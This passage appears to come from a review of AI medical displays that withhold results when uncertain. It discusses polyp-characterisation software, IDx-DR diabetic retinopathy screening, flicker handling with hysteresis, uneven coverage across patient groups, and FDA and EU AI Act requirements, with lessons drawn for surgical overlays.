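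No group saw both the deferral message and the AI's guess, so the study didn't test whether showing the guess with the message would have been better than withholding it. A trial with surgeons could test this using Bondi and colleagues' four combinations.

Withholding some results can also change how people treat the results they see. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. For half of the participants, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone received good advice on the last two decisions. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted that advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it had always advised. Among those who did not consider themselves experts, acceptance was 68.1% with abstention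 and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Abstention may not be the whole explanation. Where the AI abstained for one group, it recommended an equally good alternative to the other, even if their first choice had been fine. This unhelpful advice might have made experts less receptive to the AI. If surgeons respond like the self-described experts, a display that sometimes abstains could make them more receptive to its outlines. That would help only if the outlines it still shows are reliable.

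### The hardest cases and a person used to help

One objection to abstention is that it leaves people with the cases they also find hardest. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, participants who did not see the AI's prediction were right on 66.3% of the images that the AI classified correctly, but on 50.5% of those it got wrong. The AI's accuracy on the full set of deferred images was 57.7%, so passing them to these participants would have gained little. In the ultrasound study, doctors' errors also rose as the AI's uncertainty increased.

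The best policy is to withhold a result only where the user is likely to do better than the system. The developer would have to estimate this by testing people with the actual display, because they may perform differently without it.

People who are used to getting help may also be less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement. People with access were right about a third as often as those without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors reduced the effect but did not remove it. The experiment measured the immediate effect of having AI available, so it is only indirect evidence about surgeons who lose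 skill over years of use.

Training may help clinicians respond when the AI defers. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, deferral increased missed treatment by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software, but by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study did not test this difference for significance. Practice with cases in which the AI defers would be a simple precaution, though it needs its own trial.

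### Uneven coverage across patients

Abstention can also affect some groups of patients more than others. Suppose a display shows results for 90% of 900 patients with common anatomy but only 20% of 100 patients who have had earlier surgery. Selective error could still be 5% in both groups, so comparing error rates alone would miss the disparity. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), a study of bird and object images, therefore reports the coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus coverage in the worst-served group. Here, overall coverage is 83% and the gap is 63 percentage points.

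*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that abstention based on confidence affects small subgroups disproportionately, and cites methods that balance abstention across groups. But if the system is less accurate for patients who have had earlier surgery, equal coverage would mean showing more wrong results for them. It seems safer to apply the same error limit to every group, which requires calibration within each group, and to report coverage for each group separately and collect more training data where it is low.

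Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding results more often from some groups could be unlawful discrimination in the UK. They consider a warning flag more likely to be proportionate under the Equality Act 2010, because the decision-maker still sees the prediction. Their cases concern credit and reoffending, so the argument may not apply directly to surgery, where a wrong outline can cause immediate harm.

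### Flicker and hysteresis

On live video, a score that keeps crossing the threshold makes the result appear and disappear. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, a review, recommends stable boxes and heatmaps for this reason. Users may switch off the whole system if it distracts them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze*, based on observations of and interviews with colonoscopy staff, describes examiners doing this when the AI's signals overwhelmed them or got in the way.

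Hysteresis reduces flicker by using two thresholds. For a limit of around 10%, the display could show a result once its error probability falls below 8% and hide it only when the probability rises above 12%. Between 8% and 12%, it leaves the result shown or hidden as before. Suppose the error probability in successive frames is 7%, 9%, 11%, 9%, 11%, 13%, 11%, 9% and 7%. With a single threshold at 10%, the display would change four times. With hysteresis, it would change twice, hiding the result at 13% and restoring it at the final 7%.

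The drawback is that the display shows two results at 11%, above the limit, and hides one at 9%. If errors are especially harmful, the developer can hide results immediately at 10% and delay only showing them again. This would allow more gaps, but no result above the limit would stay on screen.

*Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry* (2026) measures flicker by dividing the view into 28 sectors and counting how often the predicted tissue changes per sector per minute. It then makes the same calculation from clinicians' labels on selected frames. This comparison matters because some changes are real, and a display that never flickered might have missed an artery coming into view.

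Other designs limit the distraction without changing the threshold. Surgeons using the system in *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* can switch individual overlays on and off. In *AI-based visualization of loose connective tissue as a dissectable layer*, surgeons evaluating an overlay on a secondary monitor reported no stress in 57% of cases and acceptable stress or less in 99%. Khan and colleagues also used a secondary monitor in the London pituitary trial and report a median acceptability rating of 4 out of 5.

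None of these studies tested hysteresis. A fair test would use the same recorded operations to compare a single threshold with separate thresholds for showing and hiding a result. It would count the wrong results shown and the correct results hidden, and measure how long surgeons took to notice a real change.

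## Polyp characterisation: live endoscopy systems with a no-prediction state

Colonoscopy already has a commercial display that sometimes shows no prediction. The endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are small growths on its lining. Some are adenomas, which can develop into cancer, and many of the others are harmless. The endoscopist normally removes nearly every polyp and sends it to a laboratory, where a pathologist identifies the type. Polyp-characterisation software predicts the type while the polyp is still on the screen.

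A reliable prediction would allow two shortcuts for diminutive polyps (5 mm or less). The endoscopist could leave a harmless-looking polyp in place if it is in the rectum or sigmoid colon, the last parts of the bowel, or could remove an adenoma and discard it without laboratory examination. If the software wrongly labels an adenoma harmless, the endoscopist may leave it in place. A wrong label on a discarded polyp can cause the patient's next colonoscopy to be scheduled for the wrong date. Any one polyp of this size poses little danger, though. *Resect and Retrieve Colorectal Polyps* cites an invasive cancer rate as low as 0.009%.

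### How three systems express doubt

GI Genius, developed by Cosmo AI and distributed by Medtronic, labels each polyp "adenoma", "non-adenoma", "no prediction" or "analysing". Biffi, Salvagnini and colleagues (2022), in *A novel AI device for real-time optical characterization of colorectal polyps*, whose team includes Cosmo AI staff, describe how it chooses:

1. In every frame, a network gives the polyp a score from 0 (non-adenoma) to 1 (adenoma).
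2. A second network rates how clearly the frame shows the polyp.
3. The software follows the polyp from frame to frame and displays "analysing" until it has enough frames.
4. It counts clear frames with scores well above 0.5 as adenoma and those well below 0.5 as non-adenoma. Scores near 0.5 count for neither.
5. If either label has a majority of the valid frames in a moving time window, the display shows it. Otherwise it shows "no prediction".

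Suppose the window holds 20 valid frames and the software ignores scores between 0.4 and 0.6. As the camera moves around one polyp, it scores 0.9 in ten frames and 0.1 in the other ten. A second polyp scores 0.55 in all 20. Both get "no prediction", although a better view might settle the first case but probably not the second.

CAD EYE, made by Fujifilm, labels a polyp hyperplastic (usually harmless) or neoplastic under blue light. It displays no probability, but it has a three-level status bar. According to Fujifilm's product page *Lower gastrointestinal tract*, level 1 means that both results appear mixed in one area, level 2 means that they appear in separate areas, and level 3 means that only one type of result appears. The bar only describes whether the results agree across the image, though an endoscopist could easily mistake it for a confidence scale. A polyp that the software gets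 uniformly wrong would reach level 3.

The bar can also be full while the label keeps switching between the two types. In *Artificial intelligence for characterization of diminutive colorectal polyps*, Van der Zander, Schreuder and colleagues (2024) report this for two of the 51 polyps on which they used CAD EYE, and independent experts agreed that the results were inconclusive. An earlier study they cite found unstable results for 7.9% of polyps. In such cases the endoscopist has to infer from the switching label that the prediction is uncertain.

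The same study tested AI4CRP, a research system from Eindhoven that does display a number. Values near 0 mean confidently benign, values near 1 mean confidently premalignant, and the label changes at 0.6. The researchers treated values between 0.36 and 0.76 as low confidence, although the paper prints the inequality signs the wrong way round. The low-confidence band matters because the cut-off is above 0.5. If the values are calibrated, a polyp at 0.55 is more likely premalignant than not, yet AI4CRP labels it benign.

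### How leaving out undecided polyps raises accuracy

AI4CRP labelled all 51 polyps, including 14 with low confidence, so its results show the effect of excluding low-confidence cases. Eight of those 14 labels were correct, and ten of the 14 polyps were premalignant.

| Treatment of the 14 doubtful polyps | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the system's labels | 41 of 51 | 80% |
| Exclude them | 33 of 37 | 89% |
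| Count them as not correctly labelled | 33 of 51 | 65% |
| Treat them all as premalignant | 43 of 51 | 84% |

Excluding the doubtful polyps raised accuracy by nine points. It corrected no labels, but it removed six of the ten errors along with eight correct answers. On a risk–coverage curve, coverage fell to 73% and selective error fell from 20% to 11%. The researchers ran this analysis after the study, on very few polyps, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

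### Three prospective studies of GI Genius

Biffi and colleagues ran GI Genius on full recordings of colonoscopies from one centre. In *White light computer-aided optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps* (2024), Rondonotti, Bergna and colleagues tested it live with 11 endoscopists at a hospital in Como, Italy. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, June 2026) covers 772 polyps from 278 patients at four Danish centres. All three studies used the pathologist's diagnosis as the reference standard. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

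| Study | Polyps | Given a label | Accuracy among those | Correctly labelled, out of all polyps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biffi and colleagues, white light | 513 | 94% | 85% | 80% |
| Biffi and colleagues, blue light | 513 | 72% | 83% | 60% |
| Rondonotti and colleagues, diminutive polyps | 460 | 81% | 80% | 65% |
| Lagström and colleagues, diminutive polyps in the rectum and sigmoid | 218 | 84% | 71% | 60% |

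In the first study, the system was almost equally accurate under white and blue light, but it left more than a quarter of polyps undecided under blue light. Ten expert endoscopists watching the same videos were correct on 82% of the polyps they labelled, slightly below the system's 85%. But they left only 1.4% of polyps undecided, so they correctly labelled about 81% of all polyps, compared with the system's 80%.

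The share of undecided polyps also depends on how researchers reduce a changing label to one result. Biffi and colleagues called a polyp undecided only if the system never labelled it adenoma or non-adenoma in the whole clip. Rondonotti and colleagues watched for at least 30 seconds and recorded the most consistent output. This difference probably explains part of why 6% of polyps were undecided in the first study and 19% in the second.

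If endoscopists relied on the software, they would presumably remove every undecided polyp. Lagström and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis, counting undecided polyps as adenomas. Accuracy fell from 71% to 63%, and specificity, the share of non-adenomas labelled correctly, fell from 33% to 24%. The paper describes this analysis as covering all polyps, but the figures fit only the diminutive ones in the rectum and sigmoid. The same calculation for the Como study gives an accuracy of 72% and a specificity of 25%.

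Specificity falls because most polyps with no prediction were not adenomas. In the Danish study, 46 of the 83 were not, and the Como figures imply 57 of 86. Endoscopists might have left many of these polyps in place, so each "no prediction" reduces the software's potential benefit.

A polyp correctly labelled "non-adenoma" can still become cancerous, because GI Genius includes sessile serrated lesions in that class. The Danish study included 89 of these lesions without dysplasia (abnormal cell growth). GI Genius labelled 34 of them non-adenoma, which counted as correct, and gave no prediction for 25. CAD EYE groups such lesions with hyperplastic polyps, while AI4CRP counts them as premalignant. Because the three systems define their target classes differently, their accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

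### Thresholds for leaving or discarding a polyp

Professional societies have set minimum standards for both shortcuts. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) asks for at least 90% sensitivity (the share of adenomas correctly identified) and at least 80% specificity before endoscopists leave polyps in place. It asks for at least 80% on both measures before they discard removed polyps.

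The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE) uses different measures. Before endoscopists leave polyps in place, it asks for a negative predictive value of at least 90%, meaning that at least nine in ten polyps judged non-adenomatous are non-adenomatous. Before they discard polyps, it asks that the date set for the next colonoscopy match the date based on laboratory results in at least 90% of cases.

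Both shortcuts apply only to diagnoses made with high confidence, and doubtful polyps still go to the laboratory. A study can therefore legitimately leave undecided polyps out of its accuracy figure, provided it also reports how many there were.

In the Danish study, GI Genius's sensitivity of 93% met the threshold for leaving polyps in place, but its specificity of 33% and negative predictive value of 74% were far too low. The negative predictive value depends heavily on how common adenomas are. They made up 63% of the labelled polyps in this analysis, but only 14% of the 325 polyps in a comparison of GI Genius and CAD EYE described in MDedge's *Two AI optical diagnosis systems*. With the Danish sensitivity and specificity, the negative predictive value in that second group would be 97%, which would comfortably pass, but even labels assigned at random there would reach 86%. The negative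 predictive value is also an average, so a system could meet the threshold even if one in ten of the polyps it labelled non-adenoma had a 50% chance of being an adenoma.

Software can also change the share of diagnoses that qualify as high-confidence. The *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* cites a multicentre study in which AI raised this share from 74.2% to 92.6%. Unless the additional high-confidence diagnoses are accurate, endoscopists would forgo laboratory examination of more polyps without good reason.

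So far, there is little evidence that the software improves decisions overall. The meta-analysis *Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Leaving Colorectal Polyps In Situ* (Hassan and Repici, 2024) found that endoscopists would wrongly leave about 8% of neoplastic polyps in place with or without the software. A second meta-analysis, *Computer-aided diagnosis for the resect-and-discard strategy for colorectal polyps* (Hassan, Maselli and colleagues, 2024), found neither benefit nor harm from using it to decide which polyps to discard.

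Newer studies have found similar results. *Computer-assisted versus unassisted optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (2026), a Montreal study of 1,827 diminutive polyps, found no difference in sensitivity for adenomas. Its endoscopists could choose whether to use the software, so the two groups may not be comparable. AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports a 2026 trial in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises cancer risk. In that trial, CAD EYE did not outperform expert endoscopists at distinguishing neoplastic from non-neoplastic lesions.

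### When the system is undecided or disagrees

In Como, the endoscopists diagnosed all 480 diminutive polyps they found, including the 89 for which the system gave no prediction. They could switch to blue light after seeing the system's output. Their high-confidence diagnoses had a specificity of 59%, compared with 38% for the system alone, so they probably rejected some of its false adenoma labels. Rondonotti and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for the 89 polyps without a prediction, so it is unclear how well the endoscopists diagnosed them.

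*Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (2024), from the group behind AI4CRP, examines disagreement between endoscopists and the system more closely. Twenty-three endoscopists diagnosed 60 polyps, first alone and then with a prediction, sometimes with a calibrated score from 0 to 100. Their accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.6%. They initially disagreed with the system in 501 cases and adopted its answer in 183 of them (36.5%). They made the appropriate choice, accepting a correct prediction or rejecting a wrong one, in 48.7% of the 501 cases.

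If every endoscopist assessed all 60 polyps and changed answers only when the prediction differed from theirs, these figures imply that they accepted about 40% of the correct advice and resisted about 71% of the wrong advice. Most of their mistakes would then have come from ignoring correct advice.

Showing the score made endoscopists less likely to follow the system, except when the score was above 60. The scale may partly explain this. A score of 5 meant high confidence that the polyp was benign, but a hurried reader could mistake it for 5% confidence. Endoscopists may also have been more willing to accept a warning than a reassurance. Displaying "benign, 95%" instead of "5" would help separate these explanations.

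In *Implementation strategies to optimize diagnostic accuracy of computer-assisted optical polyp diagnosis*, Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln (2025) propose abstaining when the endoscopist and the software disagree. A diagnosis made during the colonoscopy would replace the laboratory's only if the two agree. This rule needs no confidence value, but it cannot catch errors that both make. In the study by Biffi and colleagues, the system and all 21 endoscopists contradicted the pathologist on the same 15 polyps. The pathologist's diagnosis is the reference standard, but it may have been wrong for some of these polyps because tiny specimens are easily damaged.

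### Whether anyone checked the confidence

None of these clinical studies reports a reliability diagram or an expected calibration error (ECE). Biffi and colleagues trained their network with mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images, partly to improve its calibration, but they tested only how well the final labels matched the pathologist's. Users cannot check the scores either, because GI Genius does not display them and CAD EYE shows only a label and a status bar.

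AI4CRP comes closest to displaying calibrated confidence values, because its developers calibrated them before the clinical study. Van der Zander and colleagues found that labels outside the low-confidence band were correct more often than those inside it (89% against 57%). This suggests that the values help rank labels by how likely they are to be correct, but it doesn't show that they are calibrated, and a sample of 51 polyps would be too small to test calibration precisely.

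### What surgery can borrow

A surgical display could copy the distinction between "analysing", which means the user should keep the camera on the target, and "no prediction", which means the system has enough frames but still cannot classify the target. Dividing "no prediction" by cause would be even better, since a surgeon can do something about a poor view but not about anatomy that remains ambiguous from every angle.

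Combining frames over time is harder to transfer to surgery. A polyp changes little while the endoscopist examines it, so 30 seconds of video show the same object from different sides. A surgeon cuts and moves the tissue, so frames from 30 seconds ago may show anatomy that no longer exists. A surgical system would need a shorter window or a way to discard old frames once the scene changes.

Colonoscopy and surgery differ most in what happens after the system abstains. An endoscopist can remove a polyp the system left unclassified and have the laboratory diagnose it, which costs some money and carries a small risk from the removal. A surgeon who sees no outline for the carotid artery can use a Doppler probe or ask a colleague, but has no test that settles every case and must often decide within minutes. A 19% abstention rate that is tolerable in colonoscopy might therefore be unacceptable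 at a critical step of an operation.

Colonoscopy also produces many reference results, because pathologists examine polyps as part of normal care. A hospital could store the system's score for each polyp and check calibration every few months without asking experts to label any video. Surgical teams have no comparable routine test for the position of an artery in each frame.

If the software succeeded, endoscopists would leave polyps in place or discard them after removal, and the laboratory would no longer see the ones diagnosed with high confidence. A new camera or software version could then make those diagnoses worse without anyone noticing. ESGE guidelines recommend auditing such diagnoses, although *Diagnostic performance and agreement of auditors* notes that the best method is still unclear. For polyps that endoscopists remove, sending a random sample of the high-confidence ones to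 the laboratory would allow these checks to continue.

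## Eye screening: an authorised device that can return no result

When a polyp system shows "no prediction", an endoscopist is already looking at the polyp and can decide what to do. In screening for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes), the person operating the system may not know how to read a retinal photograph. If the software gives no result, that person has to take more photographs or send the patient elsewhere.

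IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, screens for diabetic retinopathy in primary care. In April 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff take two photographs of each eye, and the software reports that it has detected more than mild retinopathy, that it has not, or that image quality is insufficient. It displays no percentage. *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022), the FDA's clearance of a later version, lists the same three outputs.

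In IDx-DR, a separate algorithm first checks the photographs for focus, colour balance, exposure and the area of retina they show. The diagnostic algorithm gives a result only if they pass. The device therefore abstains only when the photographs are poor, and a borderline case still gets a definite answer if its photographs pass the check. Image-quality gates in surgical video have the same limitation.

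### The trial behind the authorisation

The evidence for the authorisation, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which tested IDx-DR at ten US primary care sites in 2017. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. IDx, the manufacturer, funded the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

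The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes, of whom 892 completed it. A specialist reading centre, which provided the reference standard, could not supply a complete grade for 40 of them. IDx-DR returned a usable result for 819 of the other 852 (96.1%) and no usable result for 33. Among the 819, it detected 173 of 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%. The headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from statistical models. The model for specificity corrects for the deliberate recruitment of people at higher risk.

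The high share of usable results depended on repeated attempts and pupil dilation. The operator could make up to three attempts to take photographs the software would accept. If those failed, the operator could dilate the patient's pupils with eye drops and make up to three more. About 65% of participants needed only one attempt, and 24% needed dilation.

Abràmoff and colleagues left the 33 people without a result out of the accuracy figures, although ten of them had the disease. Their worst-case analysis, which lowered sensitivity to 80.7%, covered only the 40 people without a reference grade. The effect of the 33 is easy to calculate from the published counts:

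| Treatment of the 33 people without a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Count them all as referred | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |
| Count them all as not referred | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 579 of 644 (89.9%) |

What the clinic does when the software returns no result can determine whether screening meets the trial's 85% sensitivity goal. Referring everyone without a result raises sensitivity slightly but sends more healthy people to a specialist. Treating a missing result as an all-clear lowers sensitivity below the goal.

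The exact counts are slightly uncertain because the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), gives the number of people with insufficient image quality as 38 in one place and 33 in another.

### How often clinics get no result

The share of patients who get no result varies widely in routine use. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covers 875 patients on whom the system was used at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. Only 63.4% received a result. The software rejected the photographs of 26.1%, and staff could not obtain a full set for the other 10.5%.

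The study protocol did not allow dilation, or retakes once staff had submitted the photographs. The 63.4% is close to the 65% of participants who succeeded at the first attempt in the pivotal trial, so retakes and dilation may explain much of the difference between the two studies. But the patients and equipment also differed. Half the German patients had type 1 diabetes, compared with 7% in the trial, and some were photographed with a second type of camera that often failed to produce a full set of images.

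*Reliable AI System for DR Screening*, from the American Academy of Ophthalmology, describes a clinic study in which IDx-DR could grade 61.9% of patients under 70 without dilation. That share rose to 93.5% once staff had dilated the pupils of those with unusable photographs. Among older patients, it rose from 31.0% to 85.3%.

The rejection rate also depends on operator skill. In the German study, the software rejected 46.9% of one medical student's examinations on the first day and none on the fourth. After a break of more than six months, it rejected 18.8%. The student examined only 86 patients, so the daily figures are rough, but they suggest that when the rejection rate rises, staff may need retraining before anyone changes the software.

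Tran, Estevez and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, found that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable across several deployments of AI eye screening. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* reports that only four of 1,996 images were ungradable in a screening programme that used a competing system, EyeArt. A clinic has to measure its own rate rather than assume any of these.

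Some patients are also more likely than others to receive no result. In the German study, patients who received a result were 46 on average, compared with 61 for those whose photographs were rejected and 64 for those without a full set of photographs. Staff failed to obtain a full set from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. Accuracy figures based only on patients who received a result therefore exclude some of those at greatest risk.

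A high rejection rate does not by itself show that the threshold is too strict. In the German study, images that IDx-DR rejected but ophthalmologists could grade made up 5.1% of all available images. The software rejected about 29% of the patients with photographs, so most of the rejected images were probably unreadable for specialists too. But Tran and colleagues describe another deployment in which the software rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected only 16%, so the ophthalmologist could read more than half of the images the software rejected.

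### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020) is the best-known account of the drawbacks of rejection. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used a retinal screening system from Google. Nurses had previously sent photographs to specialists elsewhere and could wait up to ten weeks for an answer. The system was meant to give one within minutes.

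Google's AI for detecting diabetic blindness rejected more than a fifth of the images. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* attributes this to a mismatch between development and use. Google had trained the system on high-resolution images, but nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light. Blur and dark areas could make a photograph ungradable.

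The nurses lost time and became frustrated. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload over a slow connection, which limited how many patients the nurses could screen in a day. Patients with rejected photographs had to come back or see a specialist, which could mean another day off work and a long journey. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that connection problems also led clinics to reschedule appointments.

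A strict threshold makes sense because blur can hide early disease, and a patient wrongly given the all-clear could lose their sight. But the cost rule for abstention also includes the harm of withholding a result, which was considerable in these clinics.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people and the software returns no result for 210, of whom 21 have the disease. If the clinic refers all 210, it sends 189 people without the disease to a specialist. Some people with the disease will not go. In Galindez, Wang and colleagues' study of LumineticsCore in New Orleans, *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, 29.8% of patients with positive results missed their eye appointment. If the same share of the 21 missed theirs, about six would remain undiagnosed.

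Now suppose the developer lowers the threshold, and the software grades these poor photographs with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%. It would miss about four people with the disease, and five of the 17 it detected would not attend, leaving nine undiagnosed. But the clinic would refer only 28 healthy people. In this example, the stricter threshold finds three more people with the disease but requires about 160 extra referrals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many specialists are available and how far patients have to travel, so a developer can't choose the threshold from image quality alone.

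The clinic can also change what happens after a rejection. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, specialists began reviewing ungradable images instead of having those patients referred automatically. The software can still reject doubtful images, but patients avoid an unnecessary journey if the specialist can read the photograph. This review takes specialist time, but less than seeing every patient in person. The review article *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* credits real-time feedback with reducing ungradable images in the Thai programme.

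A larger Thai trial shows that a system can be accurate and still reject many images. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) covered 7,651 patients, with specialists checking every image as a precaution. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy, but Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images in the trial were rejected. The trial ended in March 2020, so it may not reflect later improvements.

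### What a no-result message should contain

According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, a positive IDx-DR result includes an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist, and a negative result includes one to screen again in 12 months. When the device returns no result, its message should state the next step just as clearly.

The system's quality check can identify whether the problem is the field of view or image quality, so the operator knows whether to re-aim the camera or improve the focus and lighting. The FDA-reviewed label instructs clinics to retest immediately or refer the patient. It also warns that a patient who still has no result after dilation may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract and should see an eye specialist. This warning is important because users may treat a withheld result as reassurance, as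 Jabbour and colleagues suspected their clinicians had done.

The same three parts could appear on a surgical display:

| Part of the message | Eye screening | During surgery | Can the surgeon act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Photograph out of focus | Blood covers the view | Yes, by clearing the blood |
| Whether to try again | Retake, then dilate the pupils | Hold the camera on the area | Usually, if it takes only seconds |
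| What to do if that fails | Refer to an eye specialist | Carotid not located, check with Doppler | Yes, if the probe or a colleague is available |

A second attempt can succeed even under similar conditions. In a small repeatability study submitted to the FDA, 24 people each had the imaging procedure ten times. The software rejected five of the 240 sets of photographs, all from the same person, whose other five sets passed. But a failed attempt takes time, so the message needs to set a limit on retries. Even one 60-second upload could be too slow for a surgeon dealing with bleeding.

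The reason should point to something the surgeon can change, such as "smoke in view", rather than just report "low confidence". If the problem is unfamiliar anatomy, the display should go straight to the alternative check. Referral, the usual last step in eye screening, has no close equivalent during an operation.

The stated reason can be wrong. If the display gives blood as the reason when the real problem is unfamiliar anatomy, the surgeon will waste time washing the area. Developers should therefore test how often following the instruction leads to a correct result, and how long it takes. The full message may also be too long to read during an operation. The display could show only "Carotid not located: blood in view", and the team could be taught the next steps beforehand.

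### What regulators require

The FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR created a new device type, retinal diagnostic software, and a set of binding special controls that all devices of this type must meet. Its broader draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers medical devices that use AI. In the EU, Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act set requirements for high-risk systems. DECIDE-AI, by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), is a voluntary guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision support. None of them requires a display to show a calibrated confidence value or to abstain when in doubt:

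| Text | Calibration | Confidence value for each result | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA special controls for retinal software | Not required | Not required | Not required, but performance data must cover the available outcomes |
| FDA draft guidance | Recommends explaining any calibration | Not required | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 13 (transparency) | Not required, but instructions must give accuracy | Not required, but users must be able to interpret outputs | Not required |
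| AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | Not required | Not required | Not required, but users must be able to disregard outputs |
| AI Act, Article 15 (accuracy and robustness) | Not required, but instructions must give accuracy metrics | Not required | Not required, but fail-safe plans are one option |
| DECIDE-AI | No specific item | Asks how the study presented outputs to users | Asks how the study handled missing or low-quality data |

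The special controls require manufacturers to report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, each with a confidence interval. These intervals describe uncertainty about average performance, not about an individual patient. Manufacturers must also test how results vary with the user and camera, train users to take good photographs, and justify any analysis that treats several images from one patient as independent. Many studies of surgical video would be better if they followed this last rule.

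Positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is the closest of these measures to a confidence value. It was 72.7% in the pivotal trial but only 27.5% in the American Academy of Ophthalmology's clinic example, where about 4% of patients with gradable images had the disease. A display that printed the trial's figure beside each positive result in that clinic would greatly overstate the chance that the patient had retinopathy.

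The FDA still listed its broader guidance as a draft, marked "Not for implementation", in mid-July 2026. Its device centre has put the final version on the agency agenda's B-list of lower-priority documents. The final version will also be non-binding. The draft recommends that manufacturers explain how they chose any thresholds. Its appendices include one on usability testing and an example model card, which is a short summary of a model and its performance.

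By contrast, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final, though also non-binding. A manufacturer can use such a plan to get the FDA's advance agreement on specified changes and the tests they must pass. This could suit a display that needs recalibration for each new camera, because the manufacturer would not have to submit again each time.

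The AI Act's requirements are broader. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe known circumstances that could reduce accuracy, which for a surgical display could include smoke or an untested endoscope. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias. A manufacturer could use confidence values or abstention to help meet these duties, but the articles don't require either. If a display shows a percentage, surgeons probably can't interpret it correctly without evidence of what it predicts and how well it is calibrated.

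These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already regulated under EU safety law, including medical devices. The Act treats a medical device as high-risk only if an outside body has to assess it before sale.

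DECIDE-AI is the most relevant of these texts to a first study in an operating room. Its reporting items include the system's version and any changes during the study, how often users agreed with the system's recommendations, and any significant errors, with their causes and possible effects on patients. A team could report all of this and describe the displayed percentage in detail without testing whether it was calibrated, so researchers who want to show that a percentage is reliable have to add that test themselves.
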